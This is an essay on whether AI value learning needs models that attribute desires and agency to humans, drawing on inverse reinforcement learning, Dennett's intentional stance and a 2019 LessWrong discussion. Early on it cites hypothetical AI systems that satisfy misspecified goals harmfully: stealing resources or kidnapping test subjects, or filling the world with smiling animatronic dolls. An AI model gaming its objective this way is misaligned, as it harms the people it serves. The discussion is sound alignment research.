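# Whether value learning needs models that attribute agency and desires to humans

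## What value learning is and where attributing wants comes in

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want from evidence about them and act on what it infers. The evidence may be what people do, what they say, or how they label examples of good and bad outcomes. The reference entry *value learning* describes a learner that weighs many possible sets of values by their likelihood, and credits the idea to Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value" (2011). Value alignment is the wider project of making AI systems behave in accordance with human values, though people use the term loosely. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Value learning is narrower because it requires the system to infer what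 somebody wants.

One reason to have a system infer what people value is that a written goal tends to fail because of what it leaves out. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) gives the example of a superintelligent system whose goal is to remove cancerous cells from a human body without harming the human. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. The system might well work out that nobody intended this, but someone would still have to build it to act on what people intended. Patching the goal helps less than one might hope. In 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise positive emotion from faces, voices and body language, then building an intelligent system to bring about as much of it as possible. Soares points out that a world full of animatronic dolls would score highest. He takes the general reason from Stuart Russell: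 when a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the rest to extremes.

Soares's alternative is to train the system on labelled examples of good and bad outcomes. Programmers can train a system to spot cats in videos even though nobody can write the rule for doing so, and the same approach might work for values. The system could still produce the dolls if nobody included them among the bad examples. But a system with a refined model of humans would probably already have the information to deduce that people care whether a smiling figure has a brain. Soares therefore considers marking off part of the system's picture of the world as "the model of the operator" and writing explicit rules for extracting the operator's preferences from it.

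Attributing wants to the operator gives an extraction rule something to extract. If the model of the operator has a component for preferences, the rule can extract that component. It is hard to say what the rule should extract from a model that is a very long list of atoms.

### The basic terms

One example can illustrate all of them. Ruth eats in an office canteen that serves curry and soup. The soup is always ready, but the curry counter sometimes has a twenty-minute queue. Over many lunches, she takes curry on 73% of days without a queue and 27% of days with one.

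Those percentages are Ruth's policy, the rule that gives a person's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. (Economists also use "policy" to mean taxes and regulations, as Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of two fields that infer preferences from choices.) Ruth's policy doesn't include her reasons, so it would be the same whether she loved curry and hated waiting or her doctor had told her to avoid standing.

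A reward function gives outcomes numerical scores to represent what someone wants. Suppose Ruth's reward function gives curry 3 points and soup 2, and subtracts 2 for a twenty-minute queue. If curry has that queue only on busy days and soup never has one, curry scores 3 on a quiet day and 1 on a busy day, while soup scores 2 on both.

To get from scores to lunches one also needs a planner, the rule, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. A perfect planner would have Ruth take the curry on every quiet day and never on a busy one. She isn't that consistent. Researchers often assume instead a "Boltzmann-rational" planner, which picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score:

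$$\pi(\text{curry}\mid\text{no queue})=\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{2}}\approx 0.73,\qquad \pi(\text{curry}\mid\text{queue})=\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{2}}\approx 0.27.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as $p(R)=\pi$. The planner $p$ takes the reward function $R$ and returns the policy $\pi$, and $p$ contains all of the person's rationality and bias. Lunch is a one-step choice. When actions have later consequences (the curry makes Ruth sleepy at three o'clock), the usual assumption is that people maximise an expected sum over time, $E\left[\sum_t \beta^t r(s_t,a_t)\right]$, where $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ and $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

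Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given an assumption about the planner. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for optimal behaviour. Given Ruth's record and the Boltzmann assumption, an algorithm would infer that curry is worth one point more than soup on a quiet day and that the queue subtracts two points. It could not recover the actual rewards of 3 and 2, because rewards of 13 and 12 would lead to the same choices.

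This inference depends heavily on the assumption about the planner. If Ruth wrongly believes that the queue takes forty minutes, the same lunches imply that she minds waiting only half as much. Or she may be in her first month at the canteen, ordering soup to find out whether she likes it. Standard methods assume that the person already acts more or less optimally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) deals with people who are still learning what they like, such as a film viewer who samples many genres before settling on thrillers. Armstrong and Mindermann proved more generally that behaviour alone does not determine which pairing of planner and reward function is the right one, even with a preference for simple explanations.

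Finally, a generative model is a model that can produce the behaviour it describes. Ruth's two percentages are a simple one, because they can turn a list of quiet and busy days into a simulated year of lunches. A richer model would also produce her grumbling about the queue and her email asking for another curry counter. One argument in this debate requires a model rich enough to produce the making of the model itself.

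### Three stances and three models

In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, one works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. In the design stance, one ignores the materials and assumes the thing will work as designed. Most people predict what an alarm clock will do this way, though the method fails if the clock has been tampered with. In the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour. The observer chooses whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective matter.

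The stances are ways of predicting, but value learning needs a model that an AI system can store and consult. Three kinds of model matter here.

A microphysical model describes Ruth as particles under physical law. In principle it predicts how her body will move in any circumstances, including ones nobody has ever observed. Nobody can build such a model, but Dennett used it as a limiting case. He imagined Martians who predict the stock market from subatomic particles, down to the finger movements of a broker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. He argued that they would still miss something unless they noticed that countless other finger movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. Ruth's model likewise leaves out what makes pointing at the curry and asking for it the same choice. It contains no wants or beliefs, so nothing in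 it is labelled as what an assistant should help her with.

A statistical model summarises Ruth's behaviour. It might be the table of two percentages, or a large neural network trained on her calendar, the weather and the menu. It has the advantage of not requiring the assumption that she is rational, and it can be very accurate within the range of its data. Rawat and Rust describe the limits of this approach in economics, where such models are called "reduced-form". These models can predict the effects of some changes if the historical record contains enough similar ones, but they cannot be used to determine whether a change leaves people better off. A system that copies a policy also copies its faults, so if Ruth books meetings over noon and then goes hungry, an assistant trained to imitate her will book them too. Rohin Shah similarly argues in *What is ambitious value learning?* that imitation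 can at best match human performance, while the hope behind value learning is to exceed it.

An agent-shaped model has parts that play the roles of beliefs, wants and choice. In such a model, Ruth would like the curry, but she thinks there is a queue and dislikes waiting more, so she takes the soup. Much of the appeal of these models is that they can predict behaviour with less calculation. In another of Dennett's stories, an Earthling overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking someone who is bringing the boss home within the hour to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will pull into the drive with two people and a bottle of wine. A Martian physicist can reach the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way.

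Models that treat people as agents with wants can also help predict behaviour in conditions the data don't cover. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour offers almost no guide to what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated what Danish car buyers want and simulated other tax rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut emissions. These results are only as good as the assumption that Danes choose cars roughly as the model describes. There is more direct evidence for the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of. It fitted a function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to capture how travellers trade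 off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

An agent-shaped model of Ruth has to assume a planner, an account of how she gets from wants to choices. It leaves out whatever in her doesn't fit that pattern, and it becomes unreliable where she isn't rational in the way it assumes. Dennett concedes that when people hold contradictory beliefs or deceive themselves, the intentional stance yields no stable interpretation of what they believe or want.

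### Three questions

Even if models that treat people as agents are useful, at least three questions remain before we can conclude that people have definite wants and that the AI should find them.

- What must a model represent to count as modelling what a person wants? A perfect particle simulation of Ruth would walk to the curry counter when she does. One may hold that her wanting curry is in there, since a patient observer could work it out, or that it isn't, since no part of the simulation does the job of a want.
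- Should a model of people assign agency to them? This is closer to engineering. The answer could turn on computing cost, on accuracy, or on what the builders need the model for.
- Is real wanting a coherent target? Real wanting here means a unique, privileged answer to what a person wants, fixed by the facts about that person.

Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Dennett thinks that intelligent beings cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves, or towards their fellows if they hope to learn what those fellows know, which strongly supports assigning agency. Yet he also allows that two rival accounts of one person's beliefs and desires may be about equally good, and that in cases of self-deception there is no fact about exactly which desires the person has. So a model might need to attribute wants to be useful, even if no unique set of wants exists.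 In the Google Maps work, for example, the routes improved whether or not those 360 million parameters are the one correct account of what drivers want, and Rawat and Rust say that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

The opposite combination is also consistent. Someone could be sure that there is exactly one right answer to what Ruth wants and still advise against an agent-shaped model of her, because they think a system that simply asked her each morning would get closer to that answer than one that guessed at her planner. A strict answer to what a model must represent (some part has to do the job of a want) doesn't settle whether anyone should build that part. A lenient answer is compatible with thinking that there is one want to find in the simulation or that there are several.

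Whether value learning needs to attribute agency to people and whether people really have desires are logically separate questions, but the same evidence could bear on both. If systems trained only to predict people turned out to contain components that represent desires, that would favour attributing agency. Some would also count it as evidence that people really have desires, though it seems weak evidence for that, since a useful description need not be the only one.

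The three questions were all in play in a 2019 discussion on the forum LessWrong, under Charlie Steiner's post "Humans aren't agents - what then for value learning?". Steiner compared people to a thermostat, whose apparent goal depends on how one chooses to describe it, and commenters disputed how far the comparison goes and what it means for an AI system that has to learn from humans. Four positions matter for what follows:

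- A model of people that is full enough to account for its own making must treat at least some of them as agents.
- People want things only relative to a model that somebody has chosen, and no choice of model is the uniquely correct one.
- There are facts about what a person really wants, even if behaviour alone does not reveal them.
- An AI system can learn to act on human values without any component that models human desires.

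## The case that a full model of people must treat them as agents

Dennett argued in 1981 that a being who predicted people by physics alone would miss something real about them. In the 2019 discussion under Steiner's post, one commenter went further, arguing that a model of people detailed enough to explain how the model itself was made has to treat at least some of them as agents. The commenter also argued that anyone who asks what kind of AI we should build already relies on a notion of wanting.

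The arguments support a weaker reading of "must" much better than a stronger one. On the stronger reading, no model could fully describe people without attributing wants to them, however much computing power was available. On the weaker reading, modellers with ordinary intelligence and resources can't build a full model without doing so.

### Beings who could predict us by physics

Dennett's test for whether something has beliefs and desires is whether we can reliably predict its behaviour from the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent. This test could count ordinary objects as having beliefs and desires. During a lecture, Dennett noted that one could treat the lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and so correctly predict that it will stay put. He rules the lectern out because everyone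 already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, the stance often gives us predictions that we have no other practical way of getting.

But what is practical depends on who is predicting. Dennett credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with this objection. Suppose Martians far more intelligent than us understood us as well as engineers understand a thermostat. They could predict days in advance which ink marks would record the closing Dow Jones average, without treating anyone as wanting to buy or sell. If we have beliefs and desires only because somebody needs the intentional stance to predict us, then we have them from our point of view but not from the Martians'. Dennett agrees that this would be intolerable, and admits that he had sometimes presented his view in a way that invited this reading.

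He replies that the Martians could predict everything and still miss patterns that exist whether or not anybody needs them. The many interchangeable ways of ordering General Motors shares form one such pattern. He adds that what people do next in social life sometimes depends on whether they believe or want a particular thing, and not on any of the countless other ways in which they differ.

Dennett noticed a flaw in his story of a Martian and an Earthling who compete to predict who will arrive at Mrs Gardner's house. A Martian who enters the contest is already treating the Earthling as a being that makes predictions and wants to win. Having seen this pattern in one human, the Martian could hardly miss it in the rest. One could repair the story by having the Earthling learn Martian and pose as a Martian, but then the Martian would be taking the intentional stance towards a supposed fellow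 Martian. On Dennett's view, it would also take the stance towards itself, because it observes, theorises, predicts and communicates.

A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford objected that the Martian could include the Earthling in its calculations, so the Earthling's correct prediction would not surprise it. Dennett agreed that the Martian would foresee the words. But he thought it would still be baffled that the Earthling, which it sees as a piece of machinery, had produced a true sentence about the car with so little information about the traffic.

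The Martian's bafflement is weaker evidence that people must be modeled as agents than it seems. An Earthling who watches a rock roll down a rugged slope, and sees nothing for it to catch on, can predict that it will cross a line painted halfway down. A Martian who could only calculate each bounce would find this prediction just as uncanny, even though it attributes no desire to the rock. Critics have pointed out that such a Martian lacks a way to predict an outcome without tracing the route to it, and that this kind of reasoning doesn't require any psychology.

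The claim that the Martian must see itself as an agent seems stronger at first, but it concerns how the Martian sees itself, not how it models us. Dennett allows that Martians might fail to recognise humans as agents, as long as they have the concepts. Similarly, an AI system might need some notion of its own aims to plan, and still represent Ruth, the diner in the canteen, as a cloud of particles.

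### What makes a pattern real

Dennett's reply to Nozick depends on there being a difference between a pattern that is really there and one that an observer reads in. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, drew the line using compression. He wrote a program that printed frames of 900 dots, in which blocks of ten black dots alternated with blocks of ten white ones, with varying amounts of random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. But if only nine dots are out of place, one can send the rule for the stripes and a list of nine exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out one dot among 900, so the exceptions cost about 90 bits and the whole message is far shorter. A pattern is real, on this account, if some shorter description exists, whether or not anyone can come up with it:

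$$L(\text{rule})+L(\text{exceptions})<L(\text{data}),$$

where $L$ is length in bits. In Dennett's noisiest frame the list of exceptions is so long that knowing the rule saves nothing.

Dennett used John Conway's Game of Life to show that someone could know all the physics of a world and still miss a pattern in it. The game is a grid of cells, each on or off. Its entire physics is that, at every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. Yet some groups of cells glide across the grid and others consume the gliders, and in principle one could assemble such groups into a computer that can run any program. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would occupy about ten trillion cells, and he imagines the computer playing chess against itself.

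An observer could predict the next chess move by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who had spotted the chess could just work out White's best move. This shortcut can fail, since the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine, whereas applying the rule to every cell never gives a wrong prediction. So an observer who misses the pattern loses no accuracy, but has to do vastly more calculation and doesn't understand what is happening. Dennett thinks the shortcut saves just as much calculation with people. It is easy to predict that someone will duck if you throw a brick at them, and hopeless if you have to follow the photons to the eye and the signals to the muscles.

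He also argues that such patterns matter causally. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a different crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because it produces a particular belief more reliably in one city than in the other. Changing what the sign means to passers-by will affect the crowd more predictably than changing its colour. A physicist could calculate the crowd each sign would draw, one sign at a time, but someone who knows what people believe and want can say in advance which changes will matter.

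However, compression alone doesn't favor models that attribute wants. Suppose Ruth chooses curry or soup at 200 lunches, half of them on days with a queue. Recording each choice separately takes 200 bits. If we already know which days had a queue, and that she takes curry on 73% of days without one and 27% of days with one, an efficient code needs only about 168 bits, plus the bits needed to state the rule. That makes it a real pattern by Dennett's test. But the percentages alone produce the saving, and adding that Ruth likes curry and hates waiting wouldn't shorten the code further.

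Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, has a stricter test, which he calls the unity condition. Attributing wants is legitimate only when it unifies behaviour that would otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. A simple trigger covers all of this behaviour, so there is no reason to say that the creature wants food. Now suppose an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. If all these situations have in common is that the animal could do something to get food, or that they resemble situations where it could, then the notion of getting food unifies the behaviour in a way that no list of triggers could. It also lets us predict, for example, that the animal will go after a particular rabbit in some way or other.

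Bennett's test can also help decide which desire to attribute. A monkey that gives an alarm call might want its companions to believe there is a leopard nearby, or it might only want them to climb a tree. To support the first interpretation, we would need a range of cases in which the call gets them to respond appropriately to a leopard, whether or not that means climbing.

Ruth passes the test once we look beyond the table. She points at the curry, asks for it by name, sends a colleague to fetch it and emails the manager about a second counter. These actions involve quite different movements but share a tendency to get her curry. A thermostat fails the test. Bennett considers himself an ally of Dennett's, and thinks the word "stance" makes Dennett sound less realist than he is. But even Bennett grants that each episode, taken separately, could have a deeper and broader chemical explanation,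 though the chemistry wouldn't show that the episodes belong together.

### How much is left to the observer

Dennett's view may still make belief partly relative to the observer, because even if the patterns are really there, an observer may have a choice among them. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who predict what a woman called Ella will do using different accounts of her beliefs and desires. The accounts mostly agree, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones doesn't. Even if Brown is right, Jones can treat his own error as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether Ella would order steak or lobster. Over the long run, both accounts could predict her reliably. Dennett concludes that there might be no deeper fact about which account gives her real beliefs, and that the choice would be up to the observer.

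Ten years earlier, Dennett had thought that radically different readings of a human being were negligible in practice. He used a thermostat to explain why. One could connect a bare thermostat's mechanism to a water tank and say that its "beliefs" are about the water level. But if the thermostat also had eyes that could recognise shivering occupants, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer, it would be very hard to find another job that fit its internal states. People have far more connections to the world than that. The two positions are compatible, since rival readings could be possible but rare. Still, the case of Ella matters a lot for an AI system that has to act, because one of the readings counts a suicide as noise.

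*Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) defends the view that wants belong to approximate theories, which is another way to understand the observer's choice. Defining belief for every possible state of the world requires extending the ordinary concept beyond the range where it applies, and ordinary understanding doesn't fix a unique way to do so. That doesn't make the concept meaningless within its range. On this view, Nozick's Martians have an exact theory that doesn't need wants, while our approximate theory does.

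Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, raises a different objection: Dennett's notion fits people badly because it assumes that they are rational. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives you the wrong change, you suppose that he is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. Similarly, a man who knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives may eat it anyway because he really wants it. Dennett's starting rule is to attribute the desires a system ought to have, and it is hard to see how that rule could attribute this one. Dennett does say that one starts from perfect rationality and revises downwards, and he later had the notion of noise to account for lapses. Stich's examples still count against any argument that goes from "we must treat people as agents" to "we must treat them as ideally rational". An assistant that treated the man's choice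 as noise would miss that he really wanted the chocolate.

### A model that accounts for its own making

Dennett's Martians were outsiders, but the commenter under Steiner's post began with the person building the model. Anyone who builds an AI to get something out of it has a goal, and so counts as an agent at least with respect to that goal. The builder probably also hopes that the AI will work out the goal and pursue it. A model of people that is meant to be complete should be able to account for such builders.

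Many models of people can't account for their own creation. Control theory, the engineering discipline behind devices such as thermostats, can describe a person as something that registers a stimulus and responds. But a group of people who only responded to stimuli wouldn't write a book about control theory. Likewise, somebody who modelled Steiner as a complicated thermostat wouldn't predict that he would publish a post comparing people to thermostats. The commenter concluded that a model rich enough to generate itself will assign agency to at least some humans, enough to reflect the goals of whoever made it. The commenter considered that much agency sufficient for a discussion about modelling people for the sake of AI.

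Steiner asked whether a microphysical model that reproduces human behaviour without the intentional stance would fail to generate itself, or would count as assigning agency to someone. The commenter answered that it would generate itself, given enough computing power, but that a human without some concept of agency couldn't use physics to predict that humans will invent physics. The claim was about what people have to do in practice to predict behaviour as complex as model-making, and the commenter said an AI might not have to do the same. The commenter described these remarks as speculative ideas for research.

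With that concession, the argument no longer shows that wants are necessary in principle. It is weakest where it infers the need for agency from the failure of thermostat models. Those models fail because they are too simple to produce books or blog posts, and one can make a model more complicated without including agents, as in the particle simulation. A large language model can write an essay claiming that people are thermostats, and it takes experiments to find out whether it represents anyone's desires when it does so.

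Even if the argument works, it shows only that the model must treat its own maker as wanting something, which may be just a model of people. It doesn't follow that the model must treat Ruth as wanting curry, though it would be odd to treat programmers as agents but not their users. Agency can also be partial. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* suggests that one might attribute beliefs to a system without attributing goals, and that much more partial structures than Dennett's are reasonable.

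The commenter also made a point that recalls Dennett's Martian. Somebody who models themselves purely as a mechanism still has to decide what to do, which requires thinking of themselves as controlling what the mechanism does. So even a modeller with unlimited computing power has a reason to keep some notion of agency. But this reason again applies to the modeller's view of itself, and an AI system could see itself as an agent without seeing the people it serves that way.

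### Wants without a part of their own

Steiner also gave a counterexample that doesn't need an impossible amount of computing. It is a model with recognisable psychological parts, none of which represents what the person wants. Several parts share the role that wants play in an agent-shaped model, and they conflict or reinforce one another depending on the context. Such a model could still reproduce everything a person says about wanting. If it worked well, it would undermine the idea that the data favour models with an agent-like account of desire.

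A model of Ruth's lunches could work this way. One part makes her walk towards the smell of frying spices, another makes her restless when she stands still, a third makes her copy whoever is next to her, and a fourth composes an account of what she has just done. On a busy day, restlessness outweighs the smell and she takes the soup. At the table, the fourth part produces the sentence "I wanted curry, but the queue was too long", but no part of the model contains a score for curry or for waiting. A rule that looked for the component containing the operator's preferences, as Soares proposed, would find nothing or the wrong thing.

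Whether this counts against Dennett depends on which claim he is defending. He distinguishes a pattern in people's behaviour, which he thinks nobody can seriously doubt, from a matching pattern in their brains, which he considers a good hypothesis that might be false. *Real Patterns* illustrates the difference with a second set of striped frames, made without a rule for stripes. Dennett scattered black dots thickly around five positions, then repeatedly chose a small window of the frame at random and changed all the dots inside it to the majority colour. This produced fairly sharp bars, much like the printed ones. An observer could reasonably describe both sets as stripes, although only one came from a process that specified stripes.

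Stich recounts an example of Dennett's that makes the same point about minds. Engineers build two robots to act like a woman called Mary. One has internal processes that closely match hers, and the other produces the same actions with a quite different program. Mary's beliefs and desires predict both robots' actions equally well. Someone who attributes those beliefs and desires to the second robot is therefore saying nothing about which parts it has.

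A model of Ruth whose wants are spread throughout it may still, as a whole, behave like somebody who wants curry. If it went on to send colleagues to the counter and write to the manager, it would also pass Bennett's test. Steiner's example is evidence against the claim that a full model must contain a component for wants, but not against the claim that the model can correctly be described as wanting things. The difference matters in practice for value learning, because a system can look up what Ruth wants if its model has a separate component for her wants. With the spread-out model, it would have to study its own simulation of her, as a psychologist would study Ruth, and would need a further method for interpreting what it observed.

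Steiner didn't build such a model or show that it would predict people well, so his example is conditional. The commenter granted that people with enough computing power might be able to model themselves in something like this way, using parts of their own brains to stand in for the parts of the model, but the approach would run into trouble with people cleverer than the modeller.

### Predicting that Kasparov will win

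If Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays a randomly chosen person, you can be almost certain that he will win, though you can't say how. To predict this by simulating his thinking move by move, you would need to be about as good at chess as he is. The commenter argued that the intentional stance lets you predict the result without predicting individual moves. You assume that events will move toward what Kasparov wants, as far as his abilities allow.

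Dennett had used chess in a similar way. A typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. Someone who takes the intentional stance can narrow the options to those few, even when they can't predict which one the player will choose. They can predict the result of the game much more confidently than the next move, because a strong player has many ways to win.

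A statistical formula can make the same prediction about the result, however. The Elo system, which chess federations use, gives each player a rating based on past results. It computes an expected score from the difference between two ratings, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. If Kasparov has a rating of 2850 and his opponent 1500, his expected score is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{(1500-2850)/400}}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-3.375}}\approx 0.9996.$$

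Kasparov would drop about one point in every 2,400 games. The formula contains no desires and uses no information about chess, and one could apply it to any game with winners and losers. The commenter had already allowed that statistics could predict the win, but noted that the prediction wouldn't come from the mechanical model of Kasparov alone. That is true, but it makes statistics a third option, besides simulating Kasparov's mind and attributing wants to him.

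The formula does implicitly rely on wants in another way. Its ratings come from games in which both players were trying to win, and it assumes that they still are. If Kasparov has agreed to let a child beat him, the formula still gives him 0.9996. Anyone who knows about the agreement will predict that he loses, even if they have never seen him throw a game. A statistician could add a correction based on records of thrown games, but to sort the records they would need to know which players were trying to win, or find a substitute such as a payment from a bookmaker. The advantage of attributing wants is that one new fact about what Kasparov wants immediately corrects the prediction.

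A predictor with unlimited resources still wouldn't need a concept of wanting, because it could simulate Kasparov agreeing to lose and then losing. The commenter's argument is strongest when the modeller is less capable than the person, as most of us are at chess compared with Kasparov. An AI system more capable than the people it served wouldn't face that obstacle, but it would still have reason to save computation, because simulating Kasparov's brain is much harder than beating him at chess. That is a good reason to give such a system a model that treats people as agents, but it would no longer hold if a model without wants needed less computation.

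### What the question itself takes for granted

The commenter's other argument, which isn't about prediction, is a short dialogue. One speaker says that humans don't want things, and that it would be bad to build an AI that assumes they do. The other asks what "bad" means. The first replies that, for the purposes of the conversation, it means not leading to what the agents involved collectively want. The second then asks what "want" means, and the first has no answer.

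On this view, people already rely on a notion of wanting when they discuss what AI we *should* build. The commenter compared this to the suggestion that proofs of God's existence make explicit a notion of God already present in how a society talks. We find our wants in the standpoint from which we ask questions and make choices. We shouldn't expect to find them in a list of things that exist, such as neurons and molecules, though facts about the world may tell us more about them.

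The argument works well against someone who calls wants a fiction and then appeals to them when deciding what to build. But it depends on the first speaker's definition of "bad". Someone who thinks an AI should keep its promises or obey God, whatever anyone wants, could have defined "bad" without referring to wants, and the argument would not have applied. Value learning researchers can't easily do this, because they aim to build systems that act on what people want.

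Even for them, the conclusion is modest. Steiner accepted that he wanted things in the ordinary sense and denied only that there was a unique, privileged set of wants behind the word. The commenter allowed that the standpoint from which we ask might be confused. Clearing up the confusion could leave us without a notion of wanting, and then there would be no alignment problem in the proper sense, though other philosophical problems about AI might remain. The builders need some idea of wanting in order to say what they are trying to build, but the system may not need one. A team could decide, because of what its members want, to build a system whose model of people doesn't include wants.

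## The case that wants exist only relative to a chosen model

Charlie Steiner, an independent researcher who works on value learning, thinks an AI system has to attribute desires to people if it is going to help them. He also thinks no set of desires is uniquely correct, because people have wants only within a model that somebody has chosen. Much of his writing since 2019 is about how one might build a value learner while accepting both claims.

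### The thermostat and the Doritos

Steiner's thermostat has one temperature sensor, one set point and one output, which turns the furnace on whenever the sensed temperature is below the set point. We can predict its behavior fairly well by supposing that it wants the house to be at the set point. But if somebody blocks the vents that carry warm air upstairs, the thermostat doesn't try to unblock them, and behaves as if it wants only the downstairs to be warm.

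Steiner thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the thermostat really wanted a warm house or a warm downstairs. Someone who knows every physical fact about the thermostat has nothing further to discover. The two descriptions are different ways of summarising those facts, and both work as long as the vents are open.

One can revise the first summary to cover blocked vents, and revise it again for the next change to the house. Each revision makes the description more concrete and less like the description of an agent. Eventually it becomes something like "it wants to increase its output signal when the input voltage is below the voltage set by the dial", where the word "wants" adds nothing and a purely physical description would do just as well.

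Steiner argues that people are like this too. In the environment where humans evolved, he would behave like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. Add Doritos to the environment and he eats those instead. To cover both cases, we have to model him as wanting things that taste good. If somebody pumps heroin into his brain, he will behave like someone who wants more heroin, and anatomy and chemistry will predict this better than his tastes in food. Steiner says the fruit model failed because the new environment lay outside its domain of validity, the range of situations in which one can trust a model of somebody's wants, and not because he had wanted Doritos all along.

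So there are at least three accounts of what Steiner wants, each good over its own range, and he sees no level of idealisation that would reveal his true values. We can't identify the truest account of his wants by choosing the one with the widest range, because that is the microphysical account, which contains no wants.

As the range of environments widens, the best model moves towards chemistry less steadily for people than for thermostats. Someone who likes fruit and finds the market closed may try another shop, ask a neighbour or plant a tree. A list of triggers fitted to her usual trips to the market would predict none of this, so here a wider range favours the *more* agent-like model. The Danish car study is a real example, because the economists needed to estimate what buyers wanted in order to simulate taxes that nobody had tried. But Steiner's conclusion requires only that every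 account of a person's wants fails somewhere, and that no fact makes one account the correct one. The heroin case makes the first claim very plausible, but the second is more open to dispute. Someone could argue, for instance, that fruit and Doritos both satisfied a want for tasty food that was there from the start. On Steiner's view, this just picks the middle account, which happens to cover two of the three cases.

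### Wants as an approximation

The idea of a domain of validity comes from physics, and Steiner (2019), in *Philosophy as low-energy approximation*, compares Dennett's intentional stance to approximations that physicists use. At extreme temperatures, matter is a soup of fundamental particles. As it cools, the most energetic motions freeze out, and describing it in terms of atoms becomes a good approximation. When some materials get colder still, physicists find it convenient to describe them with quantities that apply only to superconductors. Steiner thinks the intentional stance is the same sort of approximation. It lets us predict the behavior of certain collections of atoms using a manageable number of quantities, but a human body only approximates an agent, and the approximation will break down in some physical situations.

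This makes Steiner suspicious of extreme thought experiments. Philosophers often use them to set aside the distractions of ordinary life, hoping to find out what we really think. Steiner thinks they mostly produce junk, because our intuitions don't work under such extreme conditions. The question of what we value in every physically possible situation may have no answer, though pretending it has one can still be a convenient way to predict people.

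A commenter called TAG disagreed, arguing that if a thought experiment breaks a theory, we have learned that we need a more comprehensive one. Steiner answered that there may not be one, and that people who keep looking can end up with a bad theory just because they can't see how to refute it. TAG also pointed out that models can leave out things that are there. If one physicist builds a model without friction, another can object to it without believing in hidden essences. That seems right, and it limits what "relative to a chosen model" can mean. A model in which Ruth loathes curry is a bad model of Ruth, whoever chose it. Steiner can accept this because he is talking only about good models, of which he thinks there are several.

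Steiner and TAG mostly discussed consciousness. Steiner held that seeing red means being in a state that plays a certain role in a psychological model of a person. TAG replied that the experience is more than a role, and thought one could plausibly do without agency but not without experience. If wanting something is partly a matter of how it feels, the same disagreement applies to wants, and Steiner's physics doesn't settle it.

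### Why he still wants the AI to attribute desires

If people are described as atoms, nothing they do counts as a mistake. One can even describe everyone as perfectly rational, by predicting each person's next movement from their atoms and then saying that they ranked that movement highest. On this account, a driver who doesn't wear a seatbelt wants to drive without one, and an AI system that acted on the account might preserve driving without seatbelts forever.

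Steiner thinks that driving without a seatbelt is usually dumb, because people don't want to die. He knows of no further or more universal sense in which it is irrational. The judgement depends on a description of people that includes values and choices, so a system needs such a description to make the same judgement. He therefore expects a successful value learner to describe people as having desires and beliefs, in a form that can guide its plans. The facts are compatible with more than one such description, so the system may have to learn from people how they model each other.

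When Steiner calls an AI design bad, he relies on a description of himself in the same way. He means that the design goes against his ordinary wants, which he describes as how he is modelling himself at the time.

### Four uses for a model of people

Much of the trouble, in Steiner's view, comes from treating "a good model of humans" as one thing. He distinguishes four uses that such a model might have:

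- **Predicting people.** The best model depends on what one wants to predict. A model of whether people will laugh at a joke may look quite different from a model of whether they will finish their antibiotics. Advertisers put a great deal of effort into this use.
- **Choosing good actions.** Here one judges a model by its output. Someone who asks for a parody of Cormac McCarthy wants it to be funny and doesn't mind if no actual writer would have produced it. Developers trained the GPT language models to predict text, but people value them mainly for what they write.
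- **Matching language and intuition.** If we have always talked about people as having values, we may prefer a model with a part that corresponds to the word. There can be practical reasons for this. When the law forbids a company to judge people by certain characteristics, its engineers may have to represent those characteristics explicitly so that the model can avoid using them.
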